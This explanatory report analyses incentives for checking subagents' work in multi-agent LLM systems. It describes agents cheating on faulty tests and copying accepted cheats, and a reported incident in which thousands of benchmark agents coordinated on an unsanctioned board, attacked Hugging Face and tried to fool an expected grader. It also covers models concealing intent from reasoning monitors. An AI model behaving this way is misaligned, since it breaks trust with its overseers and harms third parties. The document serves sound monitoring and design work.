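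The least realistic assumption is that the subagents' errors are independent. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that agents can inherit the same source or premise and repeat the same error, so a large majority in a vote may reflect a single mistake. An orchestrator that saved its checks for close votes would miss such a case. Suppose all ten subagents in the example rely on one source that is wrong 10% of the time. The unchecked result is then right 90% of the time, and a single check against a different source raises this to 98% if it catches 80% of such errors. That check is worth making once the grader notices 12.5% of wrong results. Checking all ten subtasks would take 10 units to prevent a failure that happens one time in ten, so it could at best break even. The orchestrator should check each source once, however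 many subagents used it.

### When the benefit goes to a teammate

In the calculation so far, the agent that pays for the check also collects the reward, but in a team, others often benefit. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses this problem for people who produce something together when nobody can see how hard each of them works. Suppose two agents can each check their own half of a job. Each check costs 6 and adds 10 to the value of the result, so both are worth making. If the agents split the value equally, each gets back only 5 of the 10 that its check adds, so neither checks. Each would need at least 60% of the value to cover its cost, which is impossible because the two shares would add up to 120%.

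Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, give the two conditions behind this. The shares can depend only on the total, since nobody observes anything else, and they have to add up to exactly that total. Under those conditions, there is generally no way of sharing that produces the best level of effort. Holmstrom's solution is to drop the second condition. An outsider could pay each agent 10 if the total reaches 20. If it falls short, the outsider pays nothing and keeps whatever the team produced. An agent that skips its check then saves 6 and loses 10. Holmstrom argued that running such schemes is a reason to have an owner who is separate from the workers, and that it gives firms an advantage over partnerships.

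The scheme has weaknesses. If an agent expects the other to skip its check, it has no reason to do its own, because the payment is lost anyway. And Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the result does not generally hold for agents who dislike risk.

Training removes the obstacle that Holmstrom identified, because the agents' rewards don't have to add up to the value of the team's result. A developer can credit every agent with the full result, as Xu and colleagues did, so that each agent weighs the whole 10 against its cost of 6. The free-riding described earlier remains. The team problem returns when firms split a payment for joint work. It also returns when the developer adds a reward for each agent's own task, because an agent that spends time checking a teammate's work loses part of that reward.

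### A game about paying for someone else's safety

Malenfant built the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game to see what language models do in this position. Each of two agents has a case with several options, and each option has a visible score. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer an easy question of its own for 0.35 points, or skip it and lose 0.10 points to look up the unsafe option in the other agent's case. An agent that looks can post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Each agent then picks an option for its own case. Picking the best safe option earns 0.15 points, and if both agents do so, each earns another 0.50.

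If the agents pass on and use the warnings correctly, an agent's payoff is:

| | Other agent looks up | Other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both look up, but an agent that looks up alone does worst, so it should look up only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will. If a look-up costs more than 0.15, an agent does better by not looking up, even if its partner does. But as long as the cost is below 0.30, both agents are better off if both look up than if neither does.

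At the standard cost of 0.10, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up every time and the team always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 teams succeeded 77.8% of the time, and teams of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, succeeded 22.2% of the time. Sol looked up 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 70% of the time at 0.30, but almost never at 0.40. It behaved more as if it were trying to get the best joint outcome than the best payoff for itself.

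To isolate the private incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always looked up and always used the warning, then varied the cost of looking up and the agent's share of the team's reward. Looking up becomes worthwhile when the agent's share exceeds 0.35 plus the cost, or 0.45 at the standard cost. On average, Sol switched within 0.013 of the predicted share and Opus within 0.030. Sol never looked up when the payoff was 0.05 below break-even and always did when it was 0.05 above.

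Other results fit the theory less well. Claude Fable 5 looked up in almost all the cases where doing so lost it points, and Opus did so in 46.3% of them. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they hadn't misread the incentive. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to sparing the other agent an unsafe choice.

It would be risky to count on this generosity. In the full game, with a real partner, Fable 5 looked up 55.6% of the time when doing so was free and 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any cost. Formatting was part of the problem, since fewer than half of its outputs at the standard cost were valid. It may also have doubted its real partner, whereas the script had given it no reason for doubt.

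The agents in this game are peers, with no manager. An orchestrator has more to gain from checking a subagent's report than a player in the game does from checking, because the check protects the orchestrator's own result. The game more closely resembles a subagent's decision about whether to double-check its findings before reporting, when the orchestrator would get most of the benefit.

### When the orchestrator learns to guess

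Models can learn to stop checking even when the grader is perfect. Malenfant used GEPA, a program that has the model rewrite its instructions after studying its own attempts and scores, then keeps the versions that score better. The score penalized look-ups and gave no credit for them. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its look-ups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The explanation is that in the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always has the highest visible score. The instructions don't mention this, but three separate runs of GEPA on Muse all arrived at the same rule, which was to treat the top option as unsafe and take the next one. Malenfant then froze the prompts and changed the pattern. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the score, and to 0% when it always had the lowest score. With its original prompt, Muse scored 89.1% and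 100% in those versions.

Three runs on Opus also reached 100% team success on the original game, so that score could not distinguish the resulting prompts. One prompt led to a lookup every time and the other two almost never did, and only the first kept working after the changes.

In terms of the rule above, the detection rate was 100% but the rise in the success rate had shrunk to zero, because a check is worthwhile only while the agent is unsure of the answer. The same could happen to an orchestrator if one subagent were reliable on every training task. The orchestrator would learn to accept that subagent's reports without reading them, and would keep doing so on tasks where the subagent was often wrong.

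Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, changes the situations that the model learns from. For each episode, it builds "twins" that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options. The two-agent game has four twins, and no rule based only on what the agents can see solves all of them. CREDIT replays each twin with the look-up and with the best alternative, and the credit is the smallest advantage of looking up in any twin. If the advantages are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the credit is 0.2. If looking up is no better than the alternative in even one twin, or the agent skips the look-up in one, the credit is zero.

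In the first of four training stages, the model learns to look up while the program passes on the warning and makes the right choice for it. The model then learns to write the warning, then to act on one, and finally to do all of this unaided. Under CREDIT, Muse and Opus looked up and succeeded every time, whichever pattern the game used. The small open-weight model OLMo-7B reached 42.2% team success, up from 2.9% under GEPA, but often failed to pass on or use what it had learned.

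CREDIT can also lead to unnecessary checking. When the unsafe option was always the lowest-scoring one, Opus kept looking up in every episode, although this never beat the best option without a look-up. It had learned to check habitually rather than to judge when checking was useful. That may be acceptable for a habit meant to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, but the extra look-ups add expense.

A developer could create a pair of reports for an orchestrator by copying a subagent's report and changing one figure to a plausible wrong one, so that the orchestrator can tell which is correct only by opening the source. This works for quotations and statistics, but not for a demand forecast, because nobody knows yet which version is wrong.

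### Paying for the check itself

A developer can also reward checking directly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this for human workers who can do a task by hand, have an AI do it, or have an AI do it and check the answer. In the paper's example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker values success at 8 and failure at −6. The employer values them at 14 and −12, and bears 30% of the worker's effort.

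For a worker to whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5, working by hand is worth 2.0 and delegating without checking is worth 3.1. If this worker is also poor at spotting the AI's errors, they therefore delegate without checking, and the employer's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9. This happens because the worker and the employer stand to lose different amounts, not because the worker is careless.

A better AI can make this worse. A faster worker, for whom the task costs 1.25, gets 3.25 from working by hand and 3.1 from using a 65% AI, so they work by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, unchecked delegation is worth 3.8 and the worker switches, which lowers the employer's payoff from about 7.1 to 6.2. An orchestrator that can either do a subtask itself or delegate it could make the same switch when its subagent improves.

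Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician's chest X-ray readings. The clinician diagnosed 17 of 38 cases correctly alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone diagnosed 14 correctly. The AI's help cut the time per case by about a third. Under the fitted model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The example illustrates the method, but one person and 38 cases are weak evidence about clinicians in general.

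When the employer pays for checking, more workers check and fewer do worse with the AI than without it. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, the model's formulas imply that a worker who is moderately good at spotting errors catches 47% of them instead of 40%. The employer's payoff, net of the reward, rises from 7.3 to 7.5.

This assumes that the employer can observe how much effort goes into checking. A developer usually sees only that a check took place. In the ten-subtask example, suppose the developer pays 1.1 for every check. A real check, which opens the source, costs 1. An empty one, in which a second subagent rereads the report and answers "confirmed", costs perhaps 0.1. Ten empty checks earn 10 after costs, and ten real ones earn 46.8 × D + 1, which is 5.7 if the grader notices 10% of wrong results. The orchestrator therefore earns more from empty checks. Both kinds collect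 the bonus, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Real checks earn more only if the detection rate is above about 19%, which is barely lower than the threshold without any bonus.

In Malenfant's experiments, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to make the check without using what it found. Training on examples of the whole procedure raised its lookup rate from 0.4% to 74.5%, but it passed on useful information only 6% of the time, and its teams succeeded 0.7% of the time.

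Rewarding the orchestrator for each error that a check uncovers avoids rewarding empty checks. But a check corrects an error only 8% of the time, so the reward per error would have to be more than 12.5 times the cost of a check. With a reward that large, an orchestrator earns more from bad subagents than from good ones, which gives it a reason to write vague briefs.

A more promising approach is to reward only checks that leave evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that breaks finished work into claims, runs a procedure to test each one, and returns a record of what it ran, what it found and what it could not settle. On 445 recorded runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it judged the outcomes more accurately than the best competing method that used a language model to score the work. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the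 acceptance condition stated in the task, and the system saved a test that anyone could run to see the failure. An orchestrator could still run trivial tests to earn the reward, but someone reading the record could tell.

Economists have studied the same problem with supervisors. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that holds the monitor accountable for monitoring, and shows when this contract gives the monitor good incentives even though its observations are private and costly. A developer could try to do this for an orchestrator by planting known errors in some of the subagents' reports during training. If one report in 20 contains a planted error, a real check catches 80% of them, and each real check reduces the orchestrator's reward by 1, then a penalty of more than 25 for each missed error makes real checks worthwhile. An empty check would not reduce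 the expected penalty. The planted errors have to resemble the subagents' own mistakes, or the orchestrator will learn to look only for the planted kind.

### Trusting the wrong reports

Rewarding the orchestrator well for checking still does little good if it can't tell a good report from a bad one. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. They asked four models for simple facts in batches, such as the release years of five books. In one set-up, the model searched the web itself. In two others, it was an orchestrator without web access that sent questions to copies of itself that could search, and it saw only their final answers. The easier questions were about events before the models' training ended, and the harder ones were about later events, which the models could not know from memory.

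On the earlier facts, the single agent and the orchestrator that had to delegate both averaged 77%. On the later facts, the single agent scored 75%, the orchestrator that had to delegate 66%, and the orchestrator that could choose 64%. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Some of the loss came from accepting bad answers. GPT-5 mistook *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, for a film and asked a subagent for the film's release year. The subagent found evidence of the book three times but guessed 1913 anyway, and the orchestrator put 1913 in its answer. When asked about another 2026 book, *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told the subagent to date a song with the same title, which it did correctly. Checking that date against a source would have confirmed it, because the mistake was in the brief. The orchestrator would have had to compare the brief with the user's question to catch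 the mistake.

In other cases the orchestrator did not accept a correct answer. A subagent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, and the orchestrator rejected this because it recalled the year as 2022. The orchestrator openly rejected at most 0.3% of correct answers. Much more often, it sent the same question out again, as it did for 6.4% of correct answers about earlier facts and 8.8% about later ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its requests for older GDP figures, although 97% or 98% of its final answers to those questions were right.

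The orchestrator can check an answer by sending the question out again, but this has the weakness of any duplicate search by the same model, and a mistaken brief can mislead the second subagent too. The orchestrator's memory is no better for checking recent facts. In this experiment the orchestrator had no other way to check, so it could hardly have learned when to trust its subagents, however it was rewarded.

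The orchestrator also couldn't see what had gone wrong. When a website refused access, a single agent still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, because it saw the refusal and could try elsewhere. With delegation, accuracy was 52% to 54%. Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling subagents to report pages they could not open. GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures rose from 43% to 51% when delegation was optional and from 35% to 44% when it was compulsory, but the single agent scored 89%. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 8 to 9 points. Returning the subagents' full records might help more, but it would defeat the purpose of delegating.

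### Delegating only what can be checked

If the orchestrator has no good way to check a result, it still has to decide whether to delegate the task at all. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call contract-first decomposition, under which an orchestrator should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the orchestrator should split the task further until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

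The arithmetic above supports the rule. For a task that nobody can verify, the orchestrator's checks correct few errors and the grader notices few, so both terms that make checking worthwhile are close to zero. Raising the reward doesn't help, for the reason *Incentive-Responsive Agents* gives. Splitting the task can raise both.

The section on demand forecasts shows the limits of splitting a task into parts that can be checked. One subagent can collect published forecasts, and the orchestrator can check each against its source. Another can convert them to the same units and years, and a program can repeat the calculation. But someone still has to judge whether one forecast deserves more weight than another, and splitting that judgement further doesn't make it easier to verify. Having the orchestrator make the judgement doesn't verify it either, but it does let the orchestrator see the evidence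 behind the answer. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, this gave an advantage of about 20 points when a source failed.

Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to verify a result. The orchestrator can inspect it directly, send it to a trusted third party, ask for a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or have several agents judge it and reward those who agree with the majority. The cryptographic proof doesn't show that the program's input data was true. Kurni's objection applies to the majority vote, since agents that share a bad source will agree and collect the reward.

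A strict version of the rule would forbid much of the open-ended research people use orchestrators for, but Tomašev and colleagues accept trust or close oversight as a substitute. They also suggest that short, low-stakes tasks with predictable results skip the formal process, because its overhead could exceed the task's value. They have not tested the framework in experiments. It seems most useful for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a trade, because checking afterward is too late. Work the user can still correct, such as a draft report, leaves more room for unverified delegation, as long as the orchestrator marks which parts it didn't check.

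Competition weakens the incentive to check work. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a market to skip expensive checks so that they can offer lower prices or faster work than their rivals. A buyer who can't tell checked work from unchecked work will choose the cheaper offer. They propose compulsory verification steps for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data, so that no agent could skip them to lower its price.

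## Accepting and monitoring subagents' work without encouraging cheating

A subagent that reads its acceptance rule learns what counts as finished, and it may also learn how to get bad work accepted. Suppose an orchestrator accepts a coding subtask once the visible tests pass. If the subagent can't solve the problem, or one of the tests is wrong, it can still find another way to make the tests pass. The orchestrator wants honest work, but its rule rewards any pass. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the rule's wording and the orchestrator's handling of rejected work can matter as much as how strict the check is.

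### One sentence about acceptance

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. The agents ran on six commercial models, though about 16,000 of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at them, and asked them to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it got past the faulty test by forbidden means. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models that weren't told each agent's experimental condition confirmed them.

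When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, although the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that a submission counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Among single agents that read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. These two groups also differed in whether they worked alone or in teams, but the 7% rate for lone agents in the earlier experiment supports the same conclusion.

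The sentence accurately described how the software labelled work, and the instructions still included the rule against cheating. Many agents apparently treated the description as overriding the rule. An orchestrator that ends its briefs with "done when the tests pass" is giving its subagents much the same description.

### What happens after the first cheat

Once the shared record contained a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was usually enough. With 78 agents in each condition, Vaid found these rates:

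| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

By contrast, none of the 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents cheated when they could see an accepted cheat, and all 84 reported the faulty test. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, so the result may not hold for other Anthropic models. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer should test the model that will do the work while it can see other agents' graded work, because a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat almost every time in a team.

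Rejecting cheats can protect the finished product without stopping subagents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat then appeared in the record with the reviewer's label, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw one cheated anyway. The workers may not have known how rarely the reviewer approved cheats, and nobody was training them on the result. Still, an orchestrator with a similarly strict check could have to throw away the work of a third of its subagents.

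Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. The label "accepted" seems to work as permission, since agents often cited it in their reasoning and copied the same cheat much less often when it had a different label. The record also gives agents a method to copy, because every correct program failed and the cheat was the only example of code that passed, whatever its label.

Annotating the record reduced copying but did not eliminate it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A header marking the record as purely informational barely reduced it, from 86% to 80% for GPT-4.1. A note that the test was faulty reduced copying more for GPT-4.1 (86% to 44%) and Terra (61% to 32%) than for Luna (95% to 81%).

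Seeing an accepted cheat on one problem made agents more likely to cheat on another in the same conversation. When the new problem had an empty record, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An orchestrator that finds a subagent has been reading a cheat does better to give the next task to a new subagent.

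The main limitations are that Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. How often a first cheat appears in ordinary use is unknown.

### Impossible tasks in July 2026

The same conditions arose by accident that summer. OpenAI was running at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their makers, spent six days at OpenAI reading about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that it describes as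 often unreliable.

The cheating usually started with agents whose task was impossible. The benchmark's developers had included such tasks unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a given software flaw can be exploited. But an agent scored only on success gains nothing from honest work on an impossible task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others believed they had already disqualified themselves, and fellow agents recruited them for risky experiments, arguing that they had no score left to lose. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one wrote before agreeing.

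METR's analysis agents tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, giving many of them more than one tag. They tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR didn't check these tags carefully, but nearly all of these agents appear to have stopped working on the task and turned to the grading.

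The agents also expected a strict grader. They had concluded from a research paper that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they spent much of their effort trying to look legitimate to it. OpenAI had not set up any such scorer. Because giving up earned nothing, the agents responded to the stricter check they expected by trying to get past it, rather than by giving up and saying so.

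The incident happened under unusual conditions. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weakened refusals. The agents that found the message board were also probably already looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to serve as subagents played an important part in making them defer to other agents. This is a problem for orchestrator designers, because a subagent that readily takes assignments from its lead may also take them from agents it doesn't know.

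### Making honest failure worth reporting

A subagent with an impossible task has two options, to cheat or to report that it can't be done. Suppose a pass earns 1, a cheat that the grader catches earns −p, and an honest report of failure earns r. If D is the detection rate, a cheat is worth

(1 − D) − D × p

on average, and r has to be higher than this for honesty to pay. Under an ordinary outcome reward r is zero, so with no penalty for being caught, any detection rate below 100% favours cheating.

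But r can also be too high, because some tasks are difficult but possible. Suppose that if a subagent kept trying, it would solve a task 30% of the time and report failure otherwise, and that the extra effort would lower its payoff by 0.1. Its expected payoff from trying is 0.3 + 0.7 × r − 0.1, which is more than r only if r is below about 0.67.

| Detection rate | What a cheat earns with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 |
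|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.80 |

If cheating is detected 50% of the time and carries no penalty, an honest report of failure should earn between 0.50 and 0.67. At 20% detection, no reward works without a penalty, because one high enough to beat cheating would also make subagents give up on tasks they could do. A penalty widens the range of workable rewards, but it also falls on honest work that the grader rejects by mistake.

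Asking for evidence makes the choice easier. A subagent that reports a faulty test can point to the test and explain why the expected answer is wrong, and the orchestrator can check that explanation with far less work than redoing the task. Opus's reports in Vaid's experiments were of this kind. Such a report could earn as much as a pass, but a report that the task "seems infeasible" should earn less.

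Impossible tasks do the most damage during training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one under GRPO, the method described earlier that compares attempts within a group. Seven fail honestly and earn 0, and one cheats and earns 1. After normalization, the cheat gets about +2.6 and the honest attempts about −0.4 each. If all eight had been honest, the model would have learned nothing from the task. So when only a pass earns credit, the model can learn only cheating from an impossible task. Developers can look for these tasks among those that nearly every attempt fails, and should read the few passing attempts before training on them.

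In an Anthropic run with 1,000 agents, the orchestrator made good use of helpers' admissions that tasks were too hard. The agents had to prove 60 mathematical statements leading up to Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), they had proved three statements after about 27 minutes, and helpers judged 47 of the others too hard for the time available. The orchestrator set those aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which the agents proved in about 70 minutes. It then returned to the hard ones. One agent had put the chance of finishing the hardest part below 1%, but the orchestrator eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, who split it into 2,418 subtasks and proved it in the 29th hour.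 The pessimistic estimate was wrong but did no harm, because the orchestrator used it to decide the order of work and not to judge the helper.

### Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record

A team needs a shared record, or its members will duplicate each other's work. But in Vaid's experiments, the record held cheats alongside honest submissions. Vaid recommends labelling a submission as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. This would have prevented most of the accepted cheats, since code fitted to a faulty visible test would normally fail a correct hidden one.

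The next step is to remove rejected cheats from the shared record. Nobody has shown that this works, and Vaid lists it as a question for future research. It is still a reasonable bet, because a third of the workers cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected, while agents with an empty record and no acceptance sentence rarely cheated. The developer should keep the full submission in a log that the subagents can't read, and can replace it in the shared record with a short note that the test is faulty and that agents should report it.

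Recording honest failures, by contrast, saves teammates from repeating dead ends, though it can also lead to a little cheating. When agents could see that six honest teammates' code had all failed, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Explaining in each entry why the code failed, and that the agent was not at fault, would probably reduce this.

A developer also needs to know where the shared record is. The Decoder notes that all subagents on Anthropic's hosted platform use the same file system. A subagent can therefore find a cheat in another subagent's file even if the orchestrator never mentions it.

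### A grader that hasn't read the worker's reasoning

The separate grader in Anthropic's "outcomes" feature judges the work without seeing the agent's reasoning. Otherwise, an agent that has convinced itself that a shortcut is fine might also convince the grader.

Repeated attempts weaken the check, however. The default limit is three attempts, and a developer can raise it to as many as 20. If a grader passes wrong work 10% of the time and its verdicts are independent, wrong work gets through 27% of the time in three attempts and 88% in 20. Real graders are more consistent across attempts, so the true figures are probably lower. But the grader's comments also show the worker what the grader looks for, which raises the chance that wrong work passes. A developer can limit this by giving the last version to a grader that took no part in the revisions.

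A grader that runs the same model as the worker will tend to share its mistakes, as duplicate searches by one model do, because a separate context doesn't give it different knowledge. Anderson recommends that monitors always run a different model, ideally from a different family, because when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, the other copies are likely to do the same. Vaid's reviewer is a partial counterexample, since Luna reviewed Luna's work and caught almost every cheat. But any reader looking for those cheats could see them in the code, which isn't true of a misunderstanding that the worker and reviewer share.

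The grader should also see more than one subagent's work at a time. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split an espionage campaign into subtasks that looked harmless and had Claude subagents carry them out. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents one at a time fails when a task is split this way. More often, the problem involves no attacker. Each section of the semiconductor report can meet its own criteria while two of them rely on incompatible figures, and only a grader that reads both sections alongside the user's original request can notice.

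### Reports that inform the orchestrator

Most of what an orchestrator knows about a subagent's work comes from the subagent's report, which the subagent writes partly to get the work accepted. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes two uses of language in delegation: "cybernetic" language steers action, as a request does, and "epistemic" language conveys what is true in a form the listener can check. Both are legitimate. A report fails when it looks like an explanation but serves to win approval.

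An orchestrator can't tell from wording alone whether a report is a true account or a gloss meant to prevent questions. In Lumbroso's example, an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report becomes checkable when the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists. The orchestrator can look, and the same reason would have favoured the older version if the facts had been reversed. Lumbroso also cites experiments in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right. A source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice helped people tell the difference.

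Lumbroso's proposed format has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence and the falsifier, which is the fact that would change the recommendation. For the section on demand forecasts, a subagent might write:

- Options: the trade association's forecast, a consultancy's forecast, or the average of the two.
- Recommendation: the trade association's.
- Rationale: it gives separate figures for car chips, which the user asked about.
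- Confidence: medium, because it predates the latest export rules.
- Falsifier: if its car figures include industrial chips, use the consultancy's.

Lumbroso's companion convention requires every completion report to name what the agent did not verify. Here the subagent might add that it hadn't read the association's notes on method. The orchestrator then knows what to check next, which a confident report without that list would not have shown. It still has to treat the list with some suspicion, since a subagent can leave out the most serious gap.

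An agent that wants approval can fill in all five parts with plausible text, as Lumbroso concedes. As a proposed safeguard, a reader who took no part in the work sees only the record and predicts what would happen if some fact changed. The developer then runs the same model again on the original brief, once unchanged and once with the new fact. If the association's car figures turn out to include industrial chips, the reader should predict a switch to the consultancy. If the user only wants a different page layout, the reader should predict no change. A model that still chooses the association in the first case may have written a falsifier that had no bearing on its choice, or may have had good reason to ignore it, so a failed prediction calls for a closer look rather than a penalty. Rerunning every decision would use too many tokens, so Lumbroso suggests testing a sample.

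There is little evidence for this so far. Lumbroso describes a few projects as illustrations but does not compare them with ordinary reports. In one project, a collaborator checked the code and found that a recommendation's premise was false, and the public record of the software decision kept both the recommendation and the note withdrawing it.

### Alarms that reach somebody in time

Some of Vaid's agents could warn the rest of the team, and early warnings worked well. When the record held one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% after the identical warning about an unlabelled cheat. Agents evidently gave the system's label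 more weight than a colleague's objection.

How a warning was delivered also mattered. An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect (78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, against 81 without the note). In 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater was enough to start others cheating. After three further rounds, 30% of agents were cheating where the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where they posted warnings.

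An orchestrator can use this by delaying acceptance for a short period so that any subagent can object. If one does, the work stays unlabelled until something other than the original check settles the objection. The orchestrator must also be able to reverse an acceptance if an objection arrives later, and it should then remove the work from the record rather than add a note to it.

Agents also need a way to report problems to a person. In the July incident, METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that did. The main reasons were that the agents thought it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and they didn't look for one. Some instead raised the problem on the message board, where the readers were the agents taking part. These are partly design failures, and a developer can address them in the brief by naming a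 reporting channel, stating that using it is part of the task, and making sure that a report doesn't use up the subagent's budget.

The reports should go to someone who can stop the run. If they go only to an orchestrator that is rewarded when the finished job passes, it has a reason to ignore them. The developer should expect a fair number of false alarms. A person who has to read 50 reports a day will soon stop reading carefully, so a separate model may have to sort them first, with a person checking a sample of the ones it dismisses.

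### Monitoring a team of 1,000 agents

Anthropic combined several controls in its proof run, on the principle that no single layer can contain a team of agents. According to Martin, each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection was to a gateway that passed requests to the model, the shared code repository and the team's database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor separately reviewed all of the team's actions. A grader checked each proof that a helper submitted to the shared main version of the project, and only proofs that Lean had verified counted.

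Each layer covers a different problem. The classifier can stop a single harmful command but has little information about the plan behind it. The offline monitor can look for patterns across many actions, but only after they have happened. The grader evaluates the proof regardless of how the subagent behaved. The sandbox limits the damage if the other layers fail.

Anthropic gave the agents a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The OpenAI agents had no approved way to communicate, so they made their own, which their developer was not watching. If agents are going to want to cooperate anyway, they are easier to monitor on a channel that the developer provides. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. This is fairly safe when Lean checks the work, because more effort can only produce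 more valid proofs or more rejected ones. If a team writing a research report got the same reminders, and its grader missed half the errors, the reminders would add pressure to pass the grader but no pressure to be correct.

### Whether to train on what the monitor finds

Monitoring will eventually catch a cheat during training, and the developer must then decide whether to lower its reward. The argument for lowering it is that a cheat the grader passed would otherwise earn full reward, and training would make the model cheat more. Counting the monitor's findings in the reward also raises the detection rate, which makes honest work and careful checking worthwhile.

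The argument against penalizing detected cheating during training is that the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep cheating. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning. After the researchers added the monitor to the training reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. Vaid also cites Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that concealment can arise even when the penalty applies only to the final actions, and that it can carry over to tasks the model hasn't seen. Anderson concludes more generally that while the bad behaviour is still associated with high reward, adding another model as a grader gives agents a reason to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it.

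Suppose 1,000 training runs include 100 cheats that the grader passes, and the monitor catches 90 of them. If the developer penalizes those 90, it discourages the kinds of cheating the monitor catches, but the other ten cheats still earn full reward. If the monitor later finds nothing, the model may have stopped cheating or may now cheat only in ways the monitor misses, and the developer can't tell which from the monitor's results. If the developer leaves the findings out of the reward, it can still use the monitor to track cheating, but all 100 cheats earn full reward, which trains the model to cheat.

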